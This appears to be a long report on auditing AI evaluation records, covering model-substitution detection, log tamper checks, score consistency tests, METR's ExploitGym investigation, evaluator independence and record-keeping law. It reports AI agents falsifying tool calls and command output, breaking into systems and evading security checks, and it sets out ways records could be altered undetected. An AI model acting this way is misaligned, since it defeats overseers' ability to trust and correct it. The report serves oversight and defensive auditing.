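1. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising each answer from the API would be if that model had written it.
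2. Honest hosts use different settings, which tend to shift all the answers together. The auditor adjusts the temperature in the calculation to cancel out this shift.
3. The auditor counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. The API fails if there are more of them than the claimed model produces under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was never higher than 6.9%. The detection rate depended strongly on the substitute. These are some of the results when it answered 10% of 200 requests:

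| Claimed model | Substitute | Detected with short answers | Detected with ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous version, from another host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous version, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Related model, Gemma-4-26B | 89% | 100% |

The second row shows a serious gap. With ordinary requests, the test never detected the previous version on its developer's own platform, even with 400 requests. When that version answered a quarter of 200 requests, the test detected it only 7% of the time. Two older methods, including an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, detected none of the 10% substitutions in the main short-answer experiments. The company designed the new test and ran the comparison itself, so it would be useful for an independent group to repeat it.

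A developer that wants to pass a dangerous-capability test would probably replace the model for the whole test, which is easier to detect than a 10% substitution. But the tests that detect substitution need a trusted copy of the weights, which an outside evaluator doesn't have for a closed model. The most direct solution is attestation of the model's identity.

Without attestation, the evaluator can save answers during the test and compare them with answers from the public service after release. This could reveal that the developer released a different model from the one it submitted for testing. Gao and colleagues suggest the same method for detecting whether an API changes over time. However, the evaluator may have tested a version without safety filters. METR tested such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one. Answers from the unfiltered version would differ from the public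 service's even if the developer had been honest, so the evaluator needs saved answers from the exact configuration that the developer plans to release.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a method that needs less access. When asked for something random, such as a number, each language model gives some answers more often than others, in a pattern of its own. The method collects one-token answers and uses this pattern as a fingerprint. Because it compares many models, it can also suggest which family an unknown model belongs to.

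A dishonest developer could try to recognize such checks and send only those prompts to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore requires audit prompts that look like ordinary user traffic. In a safety evaluation, the audit prompts should look like the test's own tasks. Otherwise, the developer could use the release candidate to answer a request for a random number, but use a weaker model when asked to break into a server.

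## Checking old records that were not protected

Nobody can rerun an old test if the developer has withdrawn the model. OpenAI deactivated the research model behind most of the July 2026 ExploitGym activity, so Wijk and colleagues could read its transcripts but could not query it. The examiner then has only the record, which often has no hash or signature to confirm that it is unaltered.

A file seldom shows whether someone has changed it. *An online algorithm for generating fractal hash chains* (2007) points out that some biological evidence decays at a measurable rate, which helps investigators date it, while digital evidence does not. A log edited yesterday can look the same as one untouched for three years. The examiner therefore has to compare the record with something a tamperer would not have controlled, or look for contradictions inside it. Before starting, they should hash the record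 as they found it and give the hash to an outsider, so that nobody can change the evidence unnoticed during the examination.

### Copies that someone else kept

A backup is usually the most complete copy. If an examiner restores an old backup of the Cybench log and finds 13 passes that the current file lists as fails, they can tell exactly which attempts were changed. Someone who alters the log can avoid detection by editing it before the first backup runs, or by waiting until the company has overwritten its old backups. An administrator with access to both copies can edit both.

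If the evaluator emailed a report, the recipients' mailboxes hold copies that the sender cannot easily reach. Many mail servers automatically sign outgoing messages to make forged email easier to detect, so an old email may carry a signature even though nobody intended it as evidence. The examiner needs the server's public key from that time to check the signature, but the sender's company may have since removed the key. The email proves only what the report contained when the evaluator sent it, so all the copies will match even if the figures were false from the start.

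Web archives keep dated copies of public pages and can reveal a quiet edit, such as the removal of a sentence about safeguards. Press coverage can too: The Decoder's launch article still gives the March 2026 scores for ARC-AGI-3 that ARC Prize's revised paper leaves out. But archives copy most pages irregularly, so a publisher who corrects a page within hours may leave no trace, and some archives remove pages at the owner's request. Archives also rarely hold transcripts, which few evaluators publish.

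Evaluation code, and sometimes results, may be stored in a repository managed with Git, a program that tracks versions of files. Git identifies each saved version by a hash that also covers the previous version, so the repository contains a hash chain even if nobody planned one. Anyone who controls the repository can rewrite its history and choose the dates, but an old identifier in a paper, an email or a colleague's copy exposes the change. A competent person would avoid detection by rewriting the history before anyone else had downloaded it, or by never saving the original result there.

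A difference between two copies does not show which one is genuine. *An online algorithm for generating fractal hash chains* warns that people can easily doctor a copy to cast doubt on valid evidence. A developer embarrassed by an outside evaluator's log could produce a "backup" with better scores. The examiner should find out who could write to each copy and give the most weight to one that neither the developer nor the evaluator could have changed.

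### Times that do not fit together

An evaluation record contains many timestamps, including those in file names, log entries and the web responses an agent received. Someone who invents or rearranges a run can easily get one wrong. For example, a log dated March cannot come from a harness version released in May, and an agent cannot make 300 tool calls in two seconds.

A clock can be wrong even if nobody tampered with it. *Signature Based Detection of User Events for Post-Mortem Forensic Analysis* (2013) cautions that an examiner may not know how the clock behind a timestamp was adjusted, and notes that investigators can also date an event by its relation to known events. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how intrusion-detection systems handle time, lists a 2006 method that estimates a clock's error by comparing it with reference sources. If the evaluator's clock was five minutes fast, all its entries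 should be about five minutes ahead of the model provider's log, so a single entry that is two hours ahead needs an explanation.

These checks are weak against someone who changes only the scores. Turning 13 passes into fails doesn't change any of the times in the log, and anyone who can write to a file can usually reset its modification date. An administrator can set the clock back before creating a false record, so all the times agree. The survey lists ProTracer, a 2016 system for tracing attacks, as assuming that the administrator has not tampered with the log, which an examiner who suspects the administrator can't assume.

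### Bills and logs kept for other purposes

Someone who alters test results may forget about records that companies keep for other purposes, such as bills. Model providers charge by the token, so an examiner can compare the bill with the test log. Suppose the Cybench log adds up to 600 million tokens, but the provider's bill for the same account and day lists 1,200 million. The evaluator may have run the test twice and kept one result. It may also have repeated crashed attempts or tried out a new tool, so the examiner should ask for the logs of the remaining usage before drawing a conclusion.

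An examiner can match the model's turns in the transcript against the provider's API log, which can show when each request arrived and how long the answer was. If only 60 of the 90 turns in a transcript have matching requests, the transcript probably contains invented turns. Network logs can confirm or contradict claims about what the agent did, such as that it worked offline or broke into a particular machine.

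All of these sources are better at exposing missing or invented runs than changed scores, because a run costs the same whether the model passes or fails. Someone altering the records can hide extra runs by charging them to another account or mixing them with ordinary use. A developer that tests its own model on its own machines may receive no outside bill, and it also controls the API and network logs. Older alterations are harder to detect because companies often delete detailed logs after a few months and may keep only the invoices.

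### Scores that the test could not have produced

Some false figures are impossible for a test of the given size. In 2017, Brown and Heathers introduced the GRIM (Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means) test to find such figures in psychology papers. GRIM relies on the fact that a sum of whole numbers is a whole number.

Suppose a developer reports 84.1% for one run of a test with 198 questions, each marked right or wrong. Because of rounding, the exact score could be anything from 84.05% up to 84.15%. The examiner multiplies both limits by the number of questions:

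`0.8405 × 198 = 166.4`

`0.8415 × 198 = 166.6`

A single run of a 198-question test cannot produce a score of 84.1%, because 166 correct answers give 83.8% and 167 give 84.3%. But if the developer averaged two runs, there were 396 answers, and 333 correct ones give 84.1%. A score that looks impossible therefore needs an explanation, but it does not prove fraud.

*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a preprint, describes a similar misunderstanding in a psychology dispute. A critic assumed that each participant in experiments on body odor had given one rating, and concluded that several averages were impossible. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of the averages possible.

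Evaluators can also have good reasons for using an unexpected denominator. *Theoria* (2026) reports an AI evaluation that requested 200 problems, of which nine crashed and content filters blocked six. No whole number of correct answers out of 200, or out of the 185 that ran, gives the reported precision of 91.43%. The figure covers only the 105 problems in the system's certified group, 96 of which the system got right.

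Rounding can also cause false alarms. In the Cybench example, 213 successes in 400 attempts are exactly 53.25%. Ordinary rounding gives 53.3%, but some software rounds halves to the nearest even digit and gives 53.2%. The test also doesn't apply to scores that include partial credit, which ARC-AGI-3 gives for each level.

The GRIM test works best on benchmarks with few questions. One run of GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, can produce only 199 of the 1,001 percentages from 0.0 to 100.0, so the test would reject about 80% of figures made up at random. With six or more runs, every percentage with one decimal place is possible. Evaluators usually average more than six runs of GPQA-Diamond, so they should report scores to two decimal places if they want outsiders to be able to check them this way.

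Scores from the same test also constrain one another. The software presented in *mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) searches for any combination of right and wrong answers that could produce all the reported scores. In one example, a classifier sorts 100 positive and 1,000 negative cases. If the classifier is a safety filter and the positive cases are harmful prompts, it catches 81 of the 100 harmful prompts and makes 931 correct decisions overall, an accuracy of 84.64%. It must therefore have let through 850 harmless prompts and wrongly blocked the other 150. If someone raised the reported detection rate to 91% without changing the other figures, the figures would no longer be consistent.

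Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, stress that such a contradiction proves that either the reported scores or the examiner's assumptions about the test are wrong. Their approach, applied to more than 100 papers on finding blood vessels in retinal images, showed that most had ranked algorithms by figures that were not comparable. The cause was inconsistent treatment of the area outside the circular image, not falsified results.

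Someone who alters records competently can pass all of these checks by changing individual answers and recalculating every score. In the Cybench example, 199 successes in 400 attempts give 49.75%, which is a possible result. Arithmetic checks mainly catch typing errors, undisclosed methods and edits made only to the summary.

### How many records to examine

Comparing every transcript with a backup or an API log may take too long, so an examiner can check a random sample. If a share f of the records is altered, the chance that k randomly chosen records include at least one altered record is:

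`P = 1 − (1 − f)^k`

The term (1 − f)^k is the chance that all k records are genuine. If 7% of the records are altered, a sample of 30 has an 89% chance of including at least one altered record. If 1% are altered, the examiner needs to sample 299 records for a 95% chance. The formula assumes that the collection is much larger than the sample. If it isn't, somewhat fewer records are enough.

Knowing how someone would want to change the score can reduce the number of records to check. If the developer wanted the Cybench score to look lower, the 13 false entries would all be among the 201 recorded fails. By the formula, a 95% chance of finding at least one requires checking about 91 records from the whole test but only 45 from the fails. The examiner should obtain a full copy of the record before choosing the sample, because otherwise whoever holds the record could repair the chosen files before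 handing them over.

When a result is close to a threshold, the examiner has to check every attempt, not just a sample. If a model succeeded in exactly 200 of 400 attempts, changing one success to a failure would put it below the 50% limit, and a sample would probably miss that change.

The formula also assumes that the examiner recognizes an alteration on sight. If they recognize only a share d of the altered records they read, the chance of finding one becomes:

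`P = 1 − (1 − f × d)^k`

If 7% of the records were altered and half of the altered records are recognizable (d = 0.5), the probability of finding at least one in a sample of 30 is 0.66, compared with 0.89 if all of them are recognizable. If nothing in the file or in any other source reveals the alteration, d is zero and a larger sample does not help.

Wijk and colleagues found no falsified tool calls when they first searched 10 to 30 transcripts for deception, but they later found them in about 7% of the transcripts. If the rate in the first group was also 7%, the probability that it contained at least one transcript with falsified tool calls was between 52% and 89%, depending on the group's size. The researchers may well have examined the evidence without recognizing it.

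### METR's examination of the ExploitGym records

The ExploitGym investigation is the most detailed published case of outsiders checking AI test records after the fact. The investigators noticed no sign that OpenAI had redacted the transcripts. They could also compare two separately created records, the agents' transcripts and a copy of the message board. Every message on the board should have an author in the transcripts, so messages without one would reveal missing transcripts.

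The investigators first tried this with about 285 transcripts OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of 100 random messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an author. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six, then repeated the check with about 300 messages and traced 25%. It estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the agents' activity. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had found by searching for the board's address, including some from the first set. The check had exposed a large gap in the records, and the investigators rewrote much of their report after OpenAI filled it.

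With about 1,300 transcripts, they traced another 100 random messages:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely author, but the transcript ends before the message | 3 |
| Found the author, but a reset erased the action | 2 |
| Found a likely author, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found the likely author of a script that sent the message | 1 |
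| Found no author | 1 |

The rows add up to 101, but the sample had 100 messages and the accompanying text implies 93, six and one. The error is too small to affect the conclusion, but it shows that careful, honest reports can also fail an arithmetic check.

From this sample, the investigators concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The second figure is lower because some transcripts had lost parts through resets or ended early. With only 100 messages, the share captured could plausibly be from 86% to 97%. The sample alone also doesn't quite establish "well over 95%", because finding one message without an author is compatible with missing agents producing about 5% of the activity.

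The result makes it unlikely that OpenAI withheld the transcripts of many agents that used the board, unless it also removed their messages. OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the messages, and the investigators could not retrieve data from its systems. Their one outside point of comparison was Hugging Face's report that it cut off the agents' access on July 13, and the transcripts are consistent with that report.

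The copy of the board is harder to trust. OpenAI made it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access. Wijk and colleagues say agents could have changed entries on July 19, a day for which the investigators had no transcripts. But their report also says that agents gained administrator access to the package store, which held the board, toward the end of the period that closed on July 13, so they may have had about a week to change it. The investigators think changes are unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make any. The tracing check could not confirm this because it started from messages that were still on the board. An agent's transcript might still mention a deleted message, but if that part of the transcript was also missing, the investigators could not find the message in either record.

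The investigators also had to work out when each action happened, since the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. They searched for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that printed the date, and estimated the times of the actions in between. To test the method, they hid known times one at a time and predicted each from its neighbors, making about 139,000 predictions. Half were within about 12 seconds of the known time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to occur close together, so the test provides little evidence of how accurate the estimates are in long stretches without any.

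OpenAI then supplied exact times for 20 actions. The investigators had read times for ten of these directly from the transcripts, and those were correct to within seconds. Their estimates for the other ten were correct to within a few minutes. Twenty matches are good evidence that the method usually works, but they cannot rule out rare large errors. One apparent case of tampering seemed to predate the message board, and the investigators suspect a wrong time, a misordered transcript or a mistaken classification. The method also relied on command output, which some agents had learned to falsify. The investigators rejected times that conflicted with the transcript's order or with its start and end, so they would have accepted a false time only if it was plausible.

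GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading for all these checks, including the search for each message's author. Mistakes in that search could make the record look less complete than it was, if the model missed an author, or more complete, if it made a false match. The investigators found errors in the analysis, such as one agent inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They also lacked the time to read much of the final search for agents evading security checks. The work used about $400,000 in API credits and covered more material than people could have in six days.

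The investigation can therefore support the claim that crude falsification was limited to small trials in the available transcripts, but it cannot show that subtle falsification was absent. An examiner who uses a model to read transcripts could measure this weakness by planting altered transcripts among the real ones. If the model found 40 of 50, d would be about 0.8 for alterations of that kind. The planted transcripts would have to include subtle alterations made by someone who had not written the model's search instructions. Repeating the search with another developer's model would also help, because some of the agents whose transcripts GPT-5.6 Sol read were copies of itself.

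## Independence, contracts and laws that secure the records

The ExploitGym investigators could examine only the records that OpenAI gave them, and OpenAI could redact what they published. Terms like these affect how much readers can rely on an outsider who vouches for a record.

### What an outside evaluator needs

An evaluator needs to choose the data it examines, because a developer that picks the transcripts can hand over 300 genuine ones and withhold the worst. Direct access to the storage system and the model also helps, because a copy can change before it reaches the evaluator. The evaluator must be free to publish, or readers can't tell whether it found nothing or wasn't allowed to report what it found.

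Finally, payment must not depend on the result. A bonus for a clean report would be an obvious conflict of interest, but even a fixed fee creates pressure if the evaluator hopes for another contract. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a broader standard, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

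The July 2026 investigation, by two employees of METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, met these requirements only in part:

| Requirement | Terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Choice of data | OpenAI selected the transcripts; the team could ask for more |
| Direct access | No access to OpenAI's storage or the main research model; talks with nine researchers |
| Freedom to publish | OpenAI could redact any non-public information; the team could describe its terms and say whether important information was missing |
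| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 in free API credits |

OpenAI also set the dates under investigation. The agreed questions did not cover how well its safeguards worked, how far the agents had broken into its systems, or how it had handled its own inquiry. Wijk and colleagues included more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. Wijk's team paraphrased some of the others, so readers have to trust the team's interpretation of that reasoning.

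The credits paid for analysis, so they were not income in the usual sense, but they still made the team dependent on OpenAI's help. OpenAI raised the team's rate limit for its model from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute and switched off filters that had been blocking the analysis. Without these changes, six days would have been far too short. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no compensation for evaluations, but uses tokens from AI companies for its research and engineering. By Anthropic's standard, that is at least a mild operational dependence.

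The investigators were more concerned about losing future access. They write that they knew a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this influenced their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims. Few evaluators admit this much, but readers still can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

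### The case for cooperation and the case against relying on it

There would have been no outside investigation of the transcripts without OpenAI's cooperation, which a hostile developer could have refused. OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied most of the missing data after the team had measured the gap. Anthropic says some evidence would help malicious actors or competitors if it were public, so an evaluator who sees it privately can tell the public more than the company could safely publish.

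An evaluator that cooperates with a developer can still report unwelcome findings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

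That access came with limits on what METR could publish. According to METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show other companies how to go faster.

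His reason may be a good one, but readers have to rely on METR's judgment and can see little of what it was based on. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) objects to this kind of reliance. Cotra was one of the ExploitGym investigators but wrote in a personal capacity. She argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make standardized claims that someone could verify. Experts need to see the evidence to debate the methods and improve them.

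Her objection is strongest for judgments about risk. Checking whether a transcript matches a hash from June requires no judgment, and two competent people will get the same answer. A developer could therefore let an evaluator publish the results of every integrity check, even for transcripts that stay secret. The developer could also publish the hash of the unredacted report alongside the redacted report. A court or regulator that later obtained the full version could then confirm that nobody had rewritten it.

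ISED recommends giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to developers. If a government institute held the unredacted evidence, the developer's trade secrets would be safe from rivals, and METR would not be the only outsider able to assess its conclusions.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but considered it unfeasible for now. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, with access like an employee's. OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman made a similar pledge the same day. Both companies have since let evaluators in, but on quite different terms.

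Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving a METR team this access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both companies were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish.

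Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is at this level. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR has the highest level of access.

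Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting company Accenture is harder to call independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

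OpenAI followed on November 16 with four organizations, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, setting its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire will study the model's internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo stresses its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

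One of those limits applies to conversations with staff. Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), let it publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a colleague deleted 25 failed runs. If every run is registered in a witnessed log, Apollo can point to the missing results without OpenAI's confirmation. Without such a log, it may have only the engineer's word.

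Critics say the access falls short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that those employees must be approved in advance. She also objects that none of the organizations can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thinks the evaluators are well chosen and the work is valuable, but agrees that they don't have employee-level access.

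CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Even if OpenAI is right, the firings may make other employees reluctant to report a deleted or altered record.

These arrangements are all voluntary, and the companies choose their evaluators. Anthropic's terms for METR come closest to meeting the four requirements, at least on paper. The main test at OpenAI will be whether the first reports contain findings the company would have preferred to leave out.

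### Three contract terms for the people who buy tests

Many tests now run on an outside company's systems, so the developer can be the one that needs evidence. When Irregular's sandboxes turned out to have internet access, its customers had to find out which of their runs this affected. In October 2026, a commentary in SC Media proposed three terms for future testing contracts.

The first is a dated record of every run, which the column compares to a receipt. If a promise that "the environment is isolated" turns out to be false, a record of the settings lets the customer work out what happened.

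The second term requires the evaluator to report defects in shared infrastructure. Ordinary contracts require notice when something goes wrong in the customer's own test. This term would also require the evaluator to notify every customer whose runs used the faulty component, even if the fault was discovered during someone else's test. The notice would list the affected runs and dates, the control that failed, any outside network traffic, and which evidence the evaluator had and had not examined.

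The third term gives the customer the right to ask which of its past runs used the faulty configuration, and the evaluator must answer. This is easy if the evaluator kept the right records. Otherwise, it may find that old logs have expired or that nobody recorded which jobs used a changed setting.

A run record for the Cybench example could look like this. The entries are invented:

| Field | Entry | What it helps to establish |
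|---|---|---|
| Run number | CY-0417, 400 attempts | Which run a later notice refers to |
| Date and time | June 3, 2026, 09:12 to 17:40 UTC | Whether the run took place while a fault existed |
| Harness and environment | Harness build 8f3a; container image 51be | Whether the run used a faulty version |
| Network policy in force | Package server only; test connection to a public website failed | Whether the model could look up answers or reach outsiders |
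| Targets | 40 task containers; no target name matches a real domain | Whether the model could have attacked a real company |
| Model and safeguards | Release candidate, snapshot 12; cyber filters off | Whether the test matched what the customer had agreed to |
| Tenancy | Separate containers; shared package server PS-2 | Whether another customer's incident could have affected the run |
| Retained evidence | Archive E-2207, hash 92ab | Which files to examine, and whether they have changed |

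The hashes, attempt count and connection test are additions to the column's list. Suppose the evaluator learns in September that build 8f3a opened the internet for some containers between May 20 and June 10. A search for that build and those dates finds CY-0417 in seconds. The connection test suggests its sandbox was closed at the start, and the archive can show whether it stayed closed.

The column doesn't address a weakness in the terms, which is that the evaluator writes the record. An evaluator that wanted to avoid blame could change "8f3a" to another build before answering the customer. The customer should receive a signed copy of the record, or at least the record's hash, on the day of the run. The contract also needs to say how long the evaluator keeps the evidence, because the customer can't use its right to have runs mapped once the logs are gone. The evaluator also makes the first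 decision about whether a defect is serious enough to report, so it could choose to stay silent. A list of defects that always count as serious, such as unintended internet access, would limit that discretion.

### What the law requires

Contracts bind only the parties that sign them. Laws can give regulators a right to see test records, but most rules so far cover reports and documentation rather than complete transcripts.

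| Rule | Who must keep what | For how long | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers: technical documentation, including the testing process and evaluation results | Ten years for the copy that a non-EU provider's representative holds | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable models: descriptions and results of their safety evaluations | At least ten years after the model enters the market | The AI Office, on request |
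| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers: technical documentation, including test logs and signed, dated test reports | Ten years after the system enters the market | National authorities |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers: the unredacted information behind published safety documents | Five years | No routine inspection |

The EU has the broadest inspection powers. The European Commission can request documents, evaluate a general-purpose model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the model or its source code. It can also fine a provider that supplies incorrect or misleading information, so a company that altered a score before sending it to the AI Office would risk being fined even if its safeguards were adequate.

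The general-purpose AI code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. For each relevant evaluation, a signatory's report to the AI Office must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the office can ask for more. Five samples would help a reader notice that a model had been refusing tasks, but if 13 of 400 results had been changed, they would have only about a 15% chance of including a changed one.

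The code also comes closest to a rule on integrity. Under its transparency chapter, signatories should protect documented information from unintended alterations. Access controls and backups would probably satisfy this. The wording doesn't clearly cover a deliberate change by the company itself, and it doesn't require a mechanism that would reveal one. In 2025, Meta declined to sign the code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so neither accepted this provision.

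The rule for high-risk systems, such as some AI used in hiring or medical devices, is the only one in the table that mentions test logs and signatures. But a signature protects the log only if it is digital and covers the whole record.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But it does not require an outside audit. Developers must keep whatever they remove from a published document for five years, but this requirement does not cover the underlying evaluation transcripts.

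The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It required large developers to keep information on their tests and results, in enough detail for a third party to replicate the tests, for as long as a model was in use plus five years. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's law and apparently replaced this duty with a narrower one to keep unredacted material. That would weaken outside checking, because replicating a test requires settings and tasks that published summaries usually omit.

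California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed requiring AI auditors to enroll in a state register before carrying out audits under state law, and giving people a way to report auditors' misconduct. A register could help the public identify auditors with conflicts of interest, but it would not give auditors access to transcripts.

None of the EU or California provisions described here requires tamper-evident storage. They rely on retention, disclosure and penalties, which work best when someone can tell that a record is false. Requiring developers to send the regulator a hash of each evaluation record when the run ends would be a small but useful addition. The regulator would not need to see the file unless it had a reason to check it.

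The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. It calls for companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC, and OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of its commitments under the accord. Such outside assessments can include examining test records, but a company that refused to show them would face no legal penalty under the accord.

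Lawsuits can compel companies to disclose records that voluntary programs do not obtain. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general describes as 80 incidents involving a "loss of control". In US litigation, parties generally have to preserve relevant evidence and can be ordered to produce it. In the METR report, OpenAI could redact whatever it considered non-public. In court, it could ask for transcripts to be kept confidential, but it could not redact them on that basis alone. The court would still have to determine whether the transcripts had been altered.

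### Safety cases that the public could replay

A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Outsiders can read the argument but usually cannot repeat the tests behind it. Advocates of publicly replayable safety cases want outsiders to be able to repeat those tests, even for closed models.

The developer would publish a hash of every model version it deploys and include that hash in the version's name. It would run the tests for the safety case inside attested hardware, which would sign the complete transcripts and the hashes of the inputs. The developer would also give an exact copy of the model to an escrow agent, an outside party that keeps it until an agreed condition is met. The condition could be that freely available models have become at least as capable in every risk area the developer tracks. The agent would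 then release the copy, and anyone could check its hash and replay the tests. Before the release, zero-knowledge proofs could confirm individual answers, if they become fast enough for large models.

Replay is difficult because the model must give exactly the same answer each time. Setting the temperature to zero is often not enough. A GPU may add numbers in a different order when it handles more requests at once, and the rounding differences can change which word the model outputs. In an agent test, one changed word can lead to a different command and then a different result. The developer would have to run the model in a slower mode that fixes the order of the calculations.

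Tests run in a sandbox are also difficult to replay because a website or package server may have changed since the original run. Outsiders could instead feed the model the recorded tool outputs, which would confirm that it wrote the recorded commands but not that the outputs are authentic.

The escrow condition is also disputed. A developer would want it to be strict, because releasing the weights gives away the model and cannot be undone. But if it is too strict, nobody may ever replay the test. A government institute could replay the test privately soon after the model's release, without publishing the weights, but the public would then have to trust the institute. Public replay years later would still expose a false transcript, and that prospect might deter a developer from creating one. By then, however, people would already have been using the model, relying on its safety case.
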